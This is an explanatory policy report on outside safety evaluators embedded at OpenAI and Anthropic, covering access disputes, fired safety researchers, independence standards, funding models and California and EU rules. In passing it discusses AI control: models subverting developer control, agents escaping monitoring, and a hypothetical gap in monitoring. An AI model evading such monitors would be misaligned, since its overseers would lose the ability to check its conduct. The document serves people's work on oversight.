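Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo must also work on OpenAI's equipment and keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

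Suppose Dana, an OpenAI engineer, knows that a colleague switched off a monitoring tool for two weekends while a new model was working inside the company. She wants to tell Apollo.

If Dana is not on OpenAI's list of approved employees, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would then know that Dana had something to say before Apollo knew what it was.

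If she is on the list, she can tell Apollo about the weekends directly. Apollo would first look for the gap in the monitoring records. If records it already had showed the gap, Apollo could report the gap without mentioning Dana or asking for an attestation, although OpenAI could still redact confidential details. If the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask for them, and OpenAI could refuse for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

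Without the records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the tool had been off. The request would have to describe the gap, and if only four people knew about it, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked. If OpenAI confirmed the gap, Apollo could publish it, and readers would have more reason to believe it than an anonymous tip. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and say that it therefore could not tell whether monitoring had covered all internal use, but the public would not learn what Dana had said.

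The rule has a legitimate purpose, because Dana could be wrong. Perhaps a second tool covered those weekends and nobody told her. Apollo could avoid publishing a rumour by asking OpenAI. But a right of reply would also let OpenAI correct mistakes, without giving it the power to keep an employee's account out of the report. And if OpenAI refused to attest, readers would not know whether it refused because the account was false, because it was embarrassing, or because it contained a trade secret.

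If Apollo could instead give Dana's account to a regulator in a report that OpenAI couldn't read, it wouldn't need to alert the company first. The attestation rule, as Apollo described it, concerns publication, so it doesn't settle whether Apollo could do this. Dana might be able to go to a regulator herself under whistleblower law, but she would then bear the risk.

### The dismissals

Employees in Dana's position would also remember that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

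Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had said or done wrong. He received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

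Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, KJZZ reported. The researchers wrote in their open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang did not say in her public post that she was dismissed for contact with evaluators, but she warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

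OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

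The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests, because both involve contact with an outside organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether OpenAI used those rules as a pretext. Nobody outside the company has enough information to decide who is right.

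The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, but not what he did wrong, can only be sure of staying safe by saying very little. The November agreements could help. Employees on an approved list know that they may speak to the evaluator, and a record of the conversation could protect them if OpenAI later falsely accused them of leaking. However, if OpenAI can read the record, it could also expose employees who criticised the company.

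Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, but for a smaller job than METR had proposed.

### Whether the pilots meet the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

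OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak with employees who are not on the list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

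The fired researchers were not persuaded. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni, quoted by thezvi, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment.

Ahmad may be right that the access is deep in places. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, which an evaluator testing a finished product would never see. But employees don't usually need their employer's permission to ask a colleague a question. Infobae reported that Transluce said at the start that its assessment was not comparable to employee-level access. Anthropic, by contrast, lets its staff share information with METR's team much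 as they would with a colleague. OpenAI might start cautiously because the industry lacks standards, but it already knows what access its own employees have. The November terms do not meet Altman's pledge, although later phases could.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published at the end of September 2026, argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo signed an agreement that gave it much less access, with the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

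By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about this narrower access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as "part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. According to Infobae, neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who is right about the negotiations.

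Even as Chen describes it, the initial access doesn't suit the task well. Apollo is supposed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Data from one training run could help with the first claim, but it could not show that no model had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported the same concern.

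An inconclusive report would embarrass OpenAI less than an unfavourable one. If a developer limits the evidence at the start, for whatever reason, it may have nothing to redact at the end. Apollo's right to describe the restrictions it worked under is a useful defence, because readers can then see that an inconclusive report does not rule out a problem, though they still won't know whether there was one.

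### What short contracts do to an evaluator's incentives

OpenAI's pilots are short, but they don't require rotation, since the same evaluators can return and OpenAI has held out the prospect of more work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include access to more models and to information about how test results affect releases. If Transluce started when OpenAI announced the agreement, it will finish around New Year, just as OpenAI is deciding what to offer next. METR is also discussing a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

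An evaluator in this position has a good reason to be careful about its first report. The next contract would give it better evidence, so it could reason that softening one criticism now will help it make a more important one later. It may be right, but if it reasons the same way under each new contract, it will never write a candid report.

The Hugging Face investigation is evidence that frankness can also lead to more access. METR and Redwood told OpenAI that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to work with a better set. But they were asking for help with their analysis, and OpenAI might have responded differently to a complaint about its management. After Meinke criticised OpenAI in public, Chen said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Still, the hope of renewal had not stopped Meinke from complaining while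 Apollo was asking for more access.

Short contracts limit familiarity and let both sides correct bad terms sooner. But each new team would have to learn from scratch how OpenAI works. The pilots could therefore lose accumulated knowledge, which is the main disadvantage of rotation, while still giving assessors an incentive to please the company.

OpenAI could reduce that incentive by committing to the next contract before it reads the first report. It could also give two evaluators the same evidence, so that if one softened a finding, the other might publish it. The METR and Apollo pilots may come close to this by accident, because both now seem to centre on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A confidential end-of-contract report that OpenAI could not consider when deciding on renewal would suit the Apollo and Transluce pilots better than METR's open-ended stay at Anthropic, because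 the two pilots have a fixed length.

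## Independence rules proposed by evaluators and researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI settled their terms with each evaluator separately. NPR reported that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and much less power than the companies they assess. Several groups have proposed common rules. The groups largely agree that evaluators should reach their own conclusions and disclose conflicts of interest. They differ more on who should choose and pay evaluators, and only one clearly calls for rotation.

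### The evaluators' letter and standard

A group of twelve research organisations, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, published a public letter on the day Anthropic named Accenture. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that a frontier developer should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it anything that depends on its findings.

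These conditions still let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The evaluator earns the same this year whatever it finds, but the developer can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the findings. To partly address this, the signatories wanted each developer to embed several organisations and encourage them to explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. This would discourage an evaluator from softening a finding only if another evaluator had seen the same evidence.

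According to DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese summary, the signatories also asked for direct access to the developer's board and legal protection against retaliation. An evaluator with board access could report a finding without going through the managers whose work it criticised. But directors have duties to the company too, and they would probably ask those same managers about the finding.

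The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main clauses, which bar the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and require the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators also fill in a checklist about themselves, which covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

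Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR's policy sets a broader test, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test can catch a friendship or a job offer that a rule about shares would miss. However, METR applies the test to itself, and people who like a colleague are poor judges of how a stranger would see that colleague.

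### OpenAI's principles

In September, OpenAI set out its own principles, which called for developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Reuters reported that assessors would control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information. In October, OpenAI added that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

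An agreement on scope protects both sides from surprises, but evaluators sometimes need more evidence than they first expected, as the Hugging Face investigators did. A good agreement would therefore include a way to widen the scope when the evidence justifies it. OpenAI's principles, as reported, leave any widening to negotiation.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), the most ambitious proposal, appeared eight months before the developers made their pledges. It argues for rigorous outside checks of developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. Its nearly 50 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though they do not all necessarily endorse every claim in it.

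The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much trust each audit deserves. The lower an audit's level, the more the auditor relies on what the company provides. The last column of the table illustrates how an auditor might, at each level, examine a developer's claim that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 | Checking the monitoring claim |
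|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on company information | The best current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally | Test the monitor, and accept the company's account of where it runs |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Read internal records and interview staff to find agents that escape monitoring |
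| 3 | The same broad range of risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible | Confirm independently that the records are complete |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible | Rule out forged records or a hidden group of agents |

METR's team at Anthropic has internal tools and is free to talk to staff, so it looks closest to the second level. Neither rotation nor a confidential report would raise it to the fourth level, because neither would give evaluators more evidence.

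Even honest auditors can become lenient, whatever their level of access, so Brundage and colleagues also proposed safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would also have to observe a cooling-off period before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. The paper's summary doesn't say how long this period would be.

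They also recommended an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to oversee them, modelled on the PCAOB, the American nonprofit that inspects the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, an evaluator's critics have to work from whatever the evaluator chooses to publish about itself.

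The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. The Commission's AI Office reported on the discussion in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### What the proposals leave out

All of these texts leave the developer considerable influence over who examines it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) would remove much of that influence by having companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

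The table below compares their plan with the open letter's conditions on independence, expertise and transparency, the AEF-1 clauses that Bak-Coleman quoted, the summary of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and OpenAI's principles as Reuters reported them. A dash means the material doesn't address the point.

| | Open letter | AEF-1 | Frontier AI Auditing | OpenAI | Koivula and Tlaie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
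| Who selects the evaluator | Developer | – | Standard terms to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor | – | The fund |
| Who pays | Developer may, but not for a particular finding | Developer may not have financial control | Urges alternatives to payment by the developer | – | The fund |
| Limit on length of service | – | – | – | – | Rotation after a set period |
| Cooling-off period | – | – | Yes, in both directions | – | – |
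| Conflicts of interest | No ownership, governance or other significant business | Disclosure | Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships | Disclosure | Eligibility rules |
| Who receives findings | The public | – | Board, executives and sometimes regulators in full; others may get a shortened version | The public, after redaction | – |
| Who checks the evaluator | Other evaluators, indirectly | The evaluator, using a checklist | Accreditation and an oversight body | – | Accreditation |

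Only Koivula and Tlaie call for rotating assessors. They accept that long partnerships are efficient but fear that assessors will come to depend on the company. They cite the United Kingdom's rules for auditors of listed companies but don't say how long an assessor should serve.

The lack of rotation rules elsewhere is easy to understand. In September 2026 evaluators were trying to get into the developers' offices, so limits on how long they could stay were hardly urgent. Evaluators also have an interest in staying, because a long posting gives them better evidence and more influence. An organization of evaluators is therefore unlikely to press hard for limits on its members' service, even if such limits would make their findings more believable.

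The proposals also do little to keep findings from the developer. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's executives so that the company could correct factual errors. Koivula and Tlaie come closest to proposing a confidential line. They wanted a protected channel through which assessors could report attempts to interfere with their work, and penalties for companies that retaliated. Assessors could use it to report that a company had pressed them to drop a finding, but the plan doesn't extend it to findings they dropped on their own because they were worried about next year's access.

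That channel would also be for assessors, but the developer's own employees may have the most to lose. CNBC reported that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. METR's request for private staff interviews addresses this problem more directly than any general rule about evaluators' independence. But for the interviews to be private, METR would need to choose whom it interviews and keep the notes from the developer.

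### Gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 lets evaluators who are plainly compromised call themselves independent. In his view, its writers ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields like medicine. Of the 39 references he counted, nearly all are about AI, and about a third are to work by the forum's own members.

His clearest example is the question about employment. It covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or is about to join it, could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

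According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR answered no on simultaneous employment. He also found that a contributor to METR's pilot at four companies had recently left OpenAI, one of the four, and that this did not appear in the AEF-1 checklist.

The job talks are the strongest evidence so far that the prospect of future employment threatens evaluators' independence. But Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures page, and METR apparently went beyond the checklist's requirements by reporting the conflict there. The case doesn't show that the evaluator softened anything, and the assessment included an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's risk report. A stricter rule would still have taken this person off the project, or at least kept them from shaping its conclusions.

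Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under examination but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. Such an evaluator might be too harsh on Anthropic. He points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. Even so, OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to give its most sensitive information to a company its main rival has invested in, and readers might discount a harsh report.

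American cardiology associations have a more useful rule for this situation. They treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if that company makes a competing product. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. AI evaluators could adopt this rule by letting a former OpenAI engineer explain to a METR team how OpenAI's training system works, and leaving the conclusions to colleagues without ties to the company.

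Some of his other complaints would be harder to fix with a better form. He argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access shapes an evaluation. An evaluator could disclose this pressure, as METR has, but removing it would require changing who grants access.

### Separating payment from findings

A developer can still stop paying an evaluator despite a fixed fee, a disclosure form and a promise of editorial control. Three other sources of funding could reduce that power.

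Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund to which each top company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, which they compared to the average audit fee at a large American listed company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

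Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, spend $20 billion, $60 billion and $100 billion in a year on data centres and equipment for AI. At 0.05% of that spending, Alder pays $10 million, Birch $30 million and Cedar $50 million, so the fund has $90 million. If a team of six evaluators costs $12 million a year, including salaries, secure offices and a great deal of computing, the fund can place two teams at each developer for $72 million. That leaves $18 million to train new evaluators and re-examine some of the teams' work.

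Birch prefers a team from a consultancy that also installs its products, but the fund picks a nonprofit with no such business. Birch may object if a team member has a conflict or poses a security risk, but it may not propose a replacement. Six months later the team publishes a report that embarrasses Birch. The fund pays the team as usual, and Birch's contribution for the next year still depends only on its spending. When the team's term ends, the fund decides whether to renew it.

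Birch no longer controls the team's income, but it still controls the building. It could answer questions slowly or interpret the agreed scope as narrowly as possible, so the fund would need at least the right to announce that Birch was obstructing the team. If the scheme were voluntary, Birch could also threaten to leave, which would cut the fund's income by a third. The pressure that one evaluator used to face would then affect the fund and, through it, every evaluator in the industry. A law that made payment compulsory would remove this threat, but Birch could still restrict the team's access.

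The formula has other weaknesses. A developer that rents its computing power instead of building data centres would have little capital spending and might pay almost nothing, so total spending on computing would be a fairer base. Cedar would pay $50 million for two teams that cost $24 million, and would complain about subsidising the examination of its rivals. Because the fund's income would grow with the industry, evaluators who persuaded developers to slow down would be cutting their own budget, which creates a conflict of interest if slowing down is sometimes the right advice.

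Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to recruit the fund's first members and provide its first money. The Forum has described how its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to the firms' judgment. If the developers also wrote the fund's rules on who qualifies as an assessor, they could regain much of the influence that the fund was supposed to take from them.

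Cost is a weak objection to the plan to have someone else choose a company's evaluator. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture, an evaluator it chose itself. That is four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind.

Government funding would make evaluators more financially independent of developers. A public body such as Britain's AISI doesn't need developers' fees, although it has relied on developers for access. But a government can also want a particular result, for example if it is seeking investment from the developer or is angry with its chief executive. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. They also doubted that governments alone would have the expertise and speed to keep up with the technology.

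David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, objects to public oversight for a different reason. In August 2026 he attacked proposals for an AI version of FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers, saying the new body would really be a government agency that tested and approved models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic profile, he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices known for long queues. He expected it to delay new models, help China, and protect the companies that had asked for it from smaller competitors.

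Delay is a fair concern about any body that must approve each release, but much less so about a fund that only pays for evaluators, because the developer can release a model while they are still working. His point about competition is harder to dismiss, because a start-up may not be able to afford the embedded teams and long reviews that large developers can easily pay for. A levy proportional to spending would avoid most of this burden, provided that small companies did not also have to supply as much office space and staff time as large ones.

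The third source of funding is philanthropy, which already pays for much of the field. Donations have allowed METR to turn down developers' fees. Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support an industry of assessors. METR's recent fundraising suggests that donations can now be large enough for one well-known organisation, but a newcomer without METR's reputation may find donors much harder to attract. Donors can also have their own interests in AI companies.

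### The donors and the revolving door

In the week after Amodei's pledge, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that money connected to Anthropic's shares was supporting METR. His post drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the claims without verifying them.

Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved Anthropic shares into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

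Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that they brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said his organisation had not received the shares. Critics were not satisfied, and one pointed out that a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Amodei's sister.

These replies answer the charge that Moskovitz would profit personally from a favorable report, but they don't fully answer the charge of a conflict of interest, because a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Still, financial ties alone don't establish Bass's allegation. The donors' interest would also have to affect what METR's staff write, and nothing in Protos' account shows how it would. METR's refusal of money from developers doesn't resolve the complaint, which is about its donors.

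Bak-Coleman makes a more careful version of this criticism. He traced the connections among AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and described billionaires investing in the companies while funding charities that support the evaluators. Staff move among all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the forum, had previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if a foundation built on oil money paid the environmental inspectors of BP and Shell.

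He anticipated the reply that particular people had sold their shares or changed their minds about their former employers. He thinks the issue is whether the public can trust the whole arrangement, whatever the individuals' motives. People involved with the forum responded to his first article and sent him AEF-1, which he criticised in his second. He argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could easily close this gap by asking their large donors about such holdings and publishing the answers, without returning any money.

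His comparison with oil is less exact than it looks. An oil company's foundation would presumably prefer that inspectors find little pollution. Many donors to AI evaluators give because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so their influence might push evaluators toward alarm. Some of the attacks Curi described were about evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI safety.

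Sacks has long accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain regulation that suits it. His criticism of METR's ties to Anthropic therefore suggests a concern that an evaluator close to the company would help it by reporting alarming results. Bass drew the opposite conclusion from similar ties and complained that METR's safety reviews of Anthropic were too positive.

METR's published work gives neither critic much support. METR reported that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. That finding doesn't refute Sacks, because it would also suit someone who wanted the public to worry about AI. But METR has also published reassuring conclusions about the agents in its pilot and some of Anthropic's earlier models, which an organisation determined to spread alarm would have had little reason to do.

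METR's reply about the Hugging Face investigator whose spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation addressed only the timing of the appointment. AI companies and safety officials gave Axios a broader defence, saying that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from the developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

### Whether the field is too small for strict rules

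The argument that nobody else could do the work has some truth in it, because the field is tiny. But AI companies and established evaluators both benefit when people believe it, and whether it is true depends on which rule they are resisting.

Disclosure doesn't remove anyone from the field, and a rule against evaluating a former employer removes very few people from each evaluation. An evaluator of about METR's size might have 48 staff, 12 of whom left a developer in the past four years, with four each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the former employees stay off evaluations of their old companies, 44 people can still evaluate each of those companies. If the evaluator also treats ties to a competitor as a conflict, as the cardiologists do, 36 people can. Either number is enough for a team of six.

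The shortage becomes serious within a specialty. Perhaps only five of the 48 can judge whether a training run is teaching a model to deceive its overseers, and three of those came from Anthropic. A strict rule would leave two people to answer the central question in an evaluation of Anthropic. Letting the other three explain but not decide would keep most of their knowledge available.

Share ownership is harder to regulate. Koivula and Tlaie noted that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their equity for some time, so barring evaluators from holding shares in any developer would exclude some of the most knowledgeable recruits. Apollo's narrower rule would let a former Anthropic employee examine another developer while holding Anthropic shares they can't yet sell, but they would still have a financial interest in the result because they own part of a rival.

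A cooling-off period after an evaluation doesn't shrink the existing pool of evaluators if it only bars them from taking a job at the developer they examined, because they can keep evaluating. It may still discourage people from becoming evaluators, since developers are the field's obvious alternative employers. A pooled fund could pay departing evaluators for some of the months when they are barred from such a job.

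The field could also grow. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives, who saw existing safety groups as too close to the top companies, were considering businesses that already test AI for clients, such as the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen. These firms could supply many more people than the nonprofits, and their staff could have fewer friendships with the developers' researchers. But the firms are also more likely to sell services to developers or install their products, so the conflict of interest would often be commercial rather than personal.

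Rotation depends less on how many evaluators exist than on how many can replace one another. SecureBio studies biological risks and could not take over METR's work on AI agents. Goodfire could study the internals of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. Accenture has enough staff to examine almost any developer, but its business interests would make its reports hard to trust. If every developer had to change its evaluator every two years, some could soon have to choose between an unqualified replacement and one with a conflict of interest.

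Bak-Coleman's map of the field shows that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and that many of the forum's members draw on the same philanthropic network. If Transluce replaced METR at Anthropic, the new team would bring a fresh perspective and a different method, but it might share METR's donors and some of its assumptions.

Rotating individuals is much easier than rotating organisations in such a small field. If four developers each had a team of six and replaced two members a year, everyone would serve three years, and the teams would need eight replacements a year in total. Some could come from the other teams if the developers accepted people who had worked at a rival. The organisations would not have to change, and each new member would have colleagues who knew how the company worked.

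## Laws and the White House accord

Voluntary rules bind only the companies that accept them. A law could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, require the full report to go to a public official, and penalise a company that ignored it. By early December 2026 the European Union had some of these powers. California was preparing to certify evaluators but did not yet require developers to use them, and the US federal government relied on a voluntary accord.

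| Instrument | Status | Who examines | Who chooses the examiner | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; detailed rules due in 2027 | Certified verification organisations and registered auditors | The developer | The verifier recommends changes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, though signing the code is voluntary | Outside evaluators under the code; the Commission's experts under the Act | The developer under the code; the Commission under the Act | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
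| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company | No legal penalty |
| California experts' report | Proposal | Licensed verification organisations | Possibly the state | An emergency shutdown in extreme cases |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Proposal | A private auditor and a federal testing centre | The developer chooses the auditor | The testing centre cannot block a release |
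| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Government staff or licensed private organisations | The government supplies or licenses them | The government may block training or release |

### California's two auditing laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in September, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state registry and independence standards for auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with California law.

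An earlier version of SB 813 gave the work to a new commission. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the commission would have chosen verification organisations from among qualified auditors to judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. It could also have suspended auditors. The signed law gives the work to an existing state agency, the Government Operations Agency.

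The two laws create a supply of approved examiners, but neither requires frontier developers to hire them, so another law would have to create the demand. Approving examiners will take time. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the state originally had until 2028 to start certifying verifiers. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom told the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete the first steps on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

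The criteria could set many of the terms that evaluators now negotiate with each company separately. For example, the agency could refuse to certify an organisation that sells other services to the developers it examines, or limit how long an organisation may examine the same developer. A public list would also make rotation more practical, because a developer would struggle to claim that no replacement existed if the state had approved several.

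Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, still worries about contracts between evaluators and developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A certificate does not remove that worry if the developer decides which evaluators get access.

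### The experts' report

Newsom's order also asked for advice on whether to require large developers to embed verification organisations in their labs for periodic audits. The Government Operations Agency consulted four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the federal AI Safety Institute. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

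According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report called for mandatory independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Such testing would require continuing access during training, though not necessarily a permanent on-site team.

Licensed verifiers would turn California's safety standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under such a rule, an official could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. But the developer might also read the report, so a verifier hoping for more work from that developer could still soften its findings.

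CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the experts also wanted California to consider assigning verifiers to developers. They proposed letting the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. METR's Rif Saurous had told state senators in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. State assignment would relieve some of that pressure, because a developer could not replace its verifier after a harsh report.

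Their funding plan does less for independence. Developers would still pay auditors' fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would tax auditing, which the state wants more of. A developer that hired two verifiers to check each other's work could pay twice the surcharge of one that hired a single verifier.

The most drastic proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but only after it took effect. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. This would give a verifier's worst findings consequences, but most findings are less serious. A verifier that found poor record-keeping, or a monitoring system that missed a tenth of what it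 should catch, could not expect the state to shut down a model.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and members could introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His promise did not cover how verifiers are assigned, which matters more for their independence.

### Illinois and Congress

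Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In June 2026 OpenAI presented it, along with laws in California and New York, as a model for a federal system that would replace the states' rules. Under OpenAI's blueprint, each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its safety framework and whether its internal controls worked.

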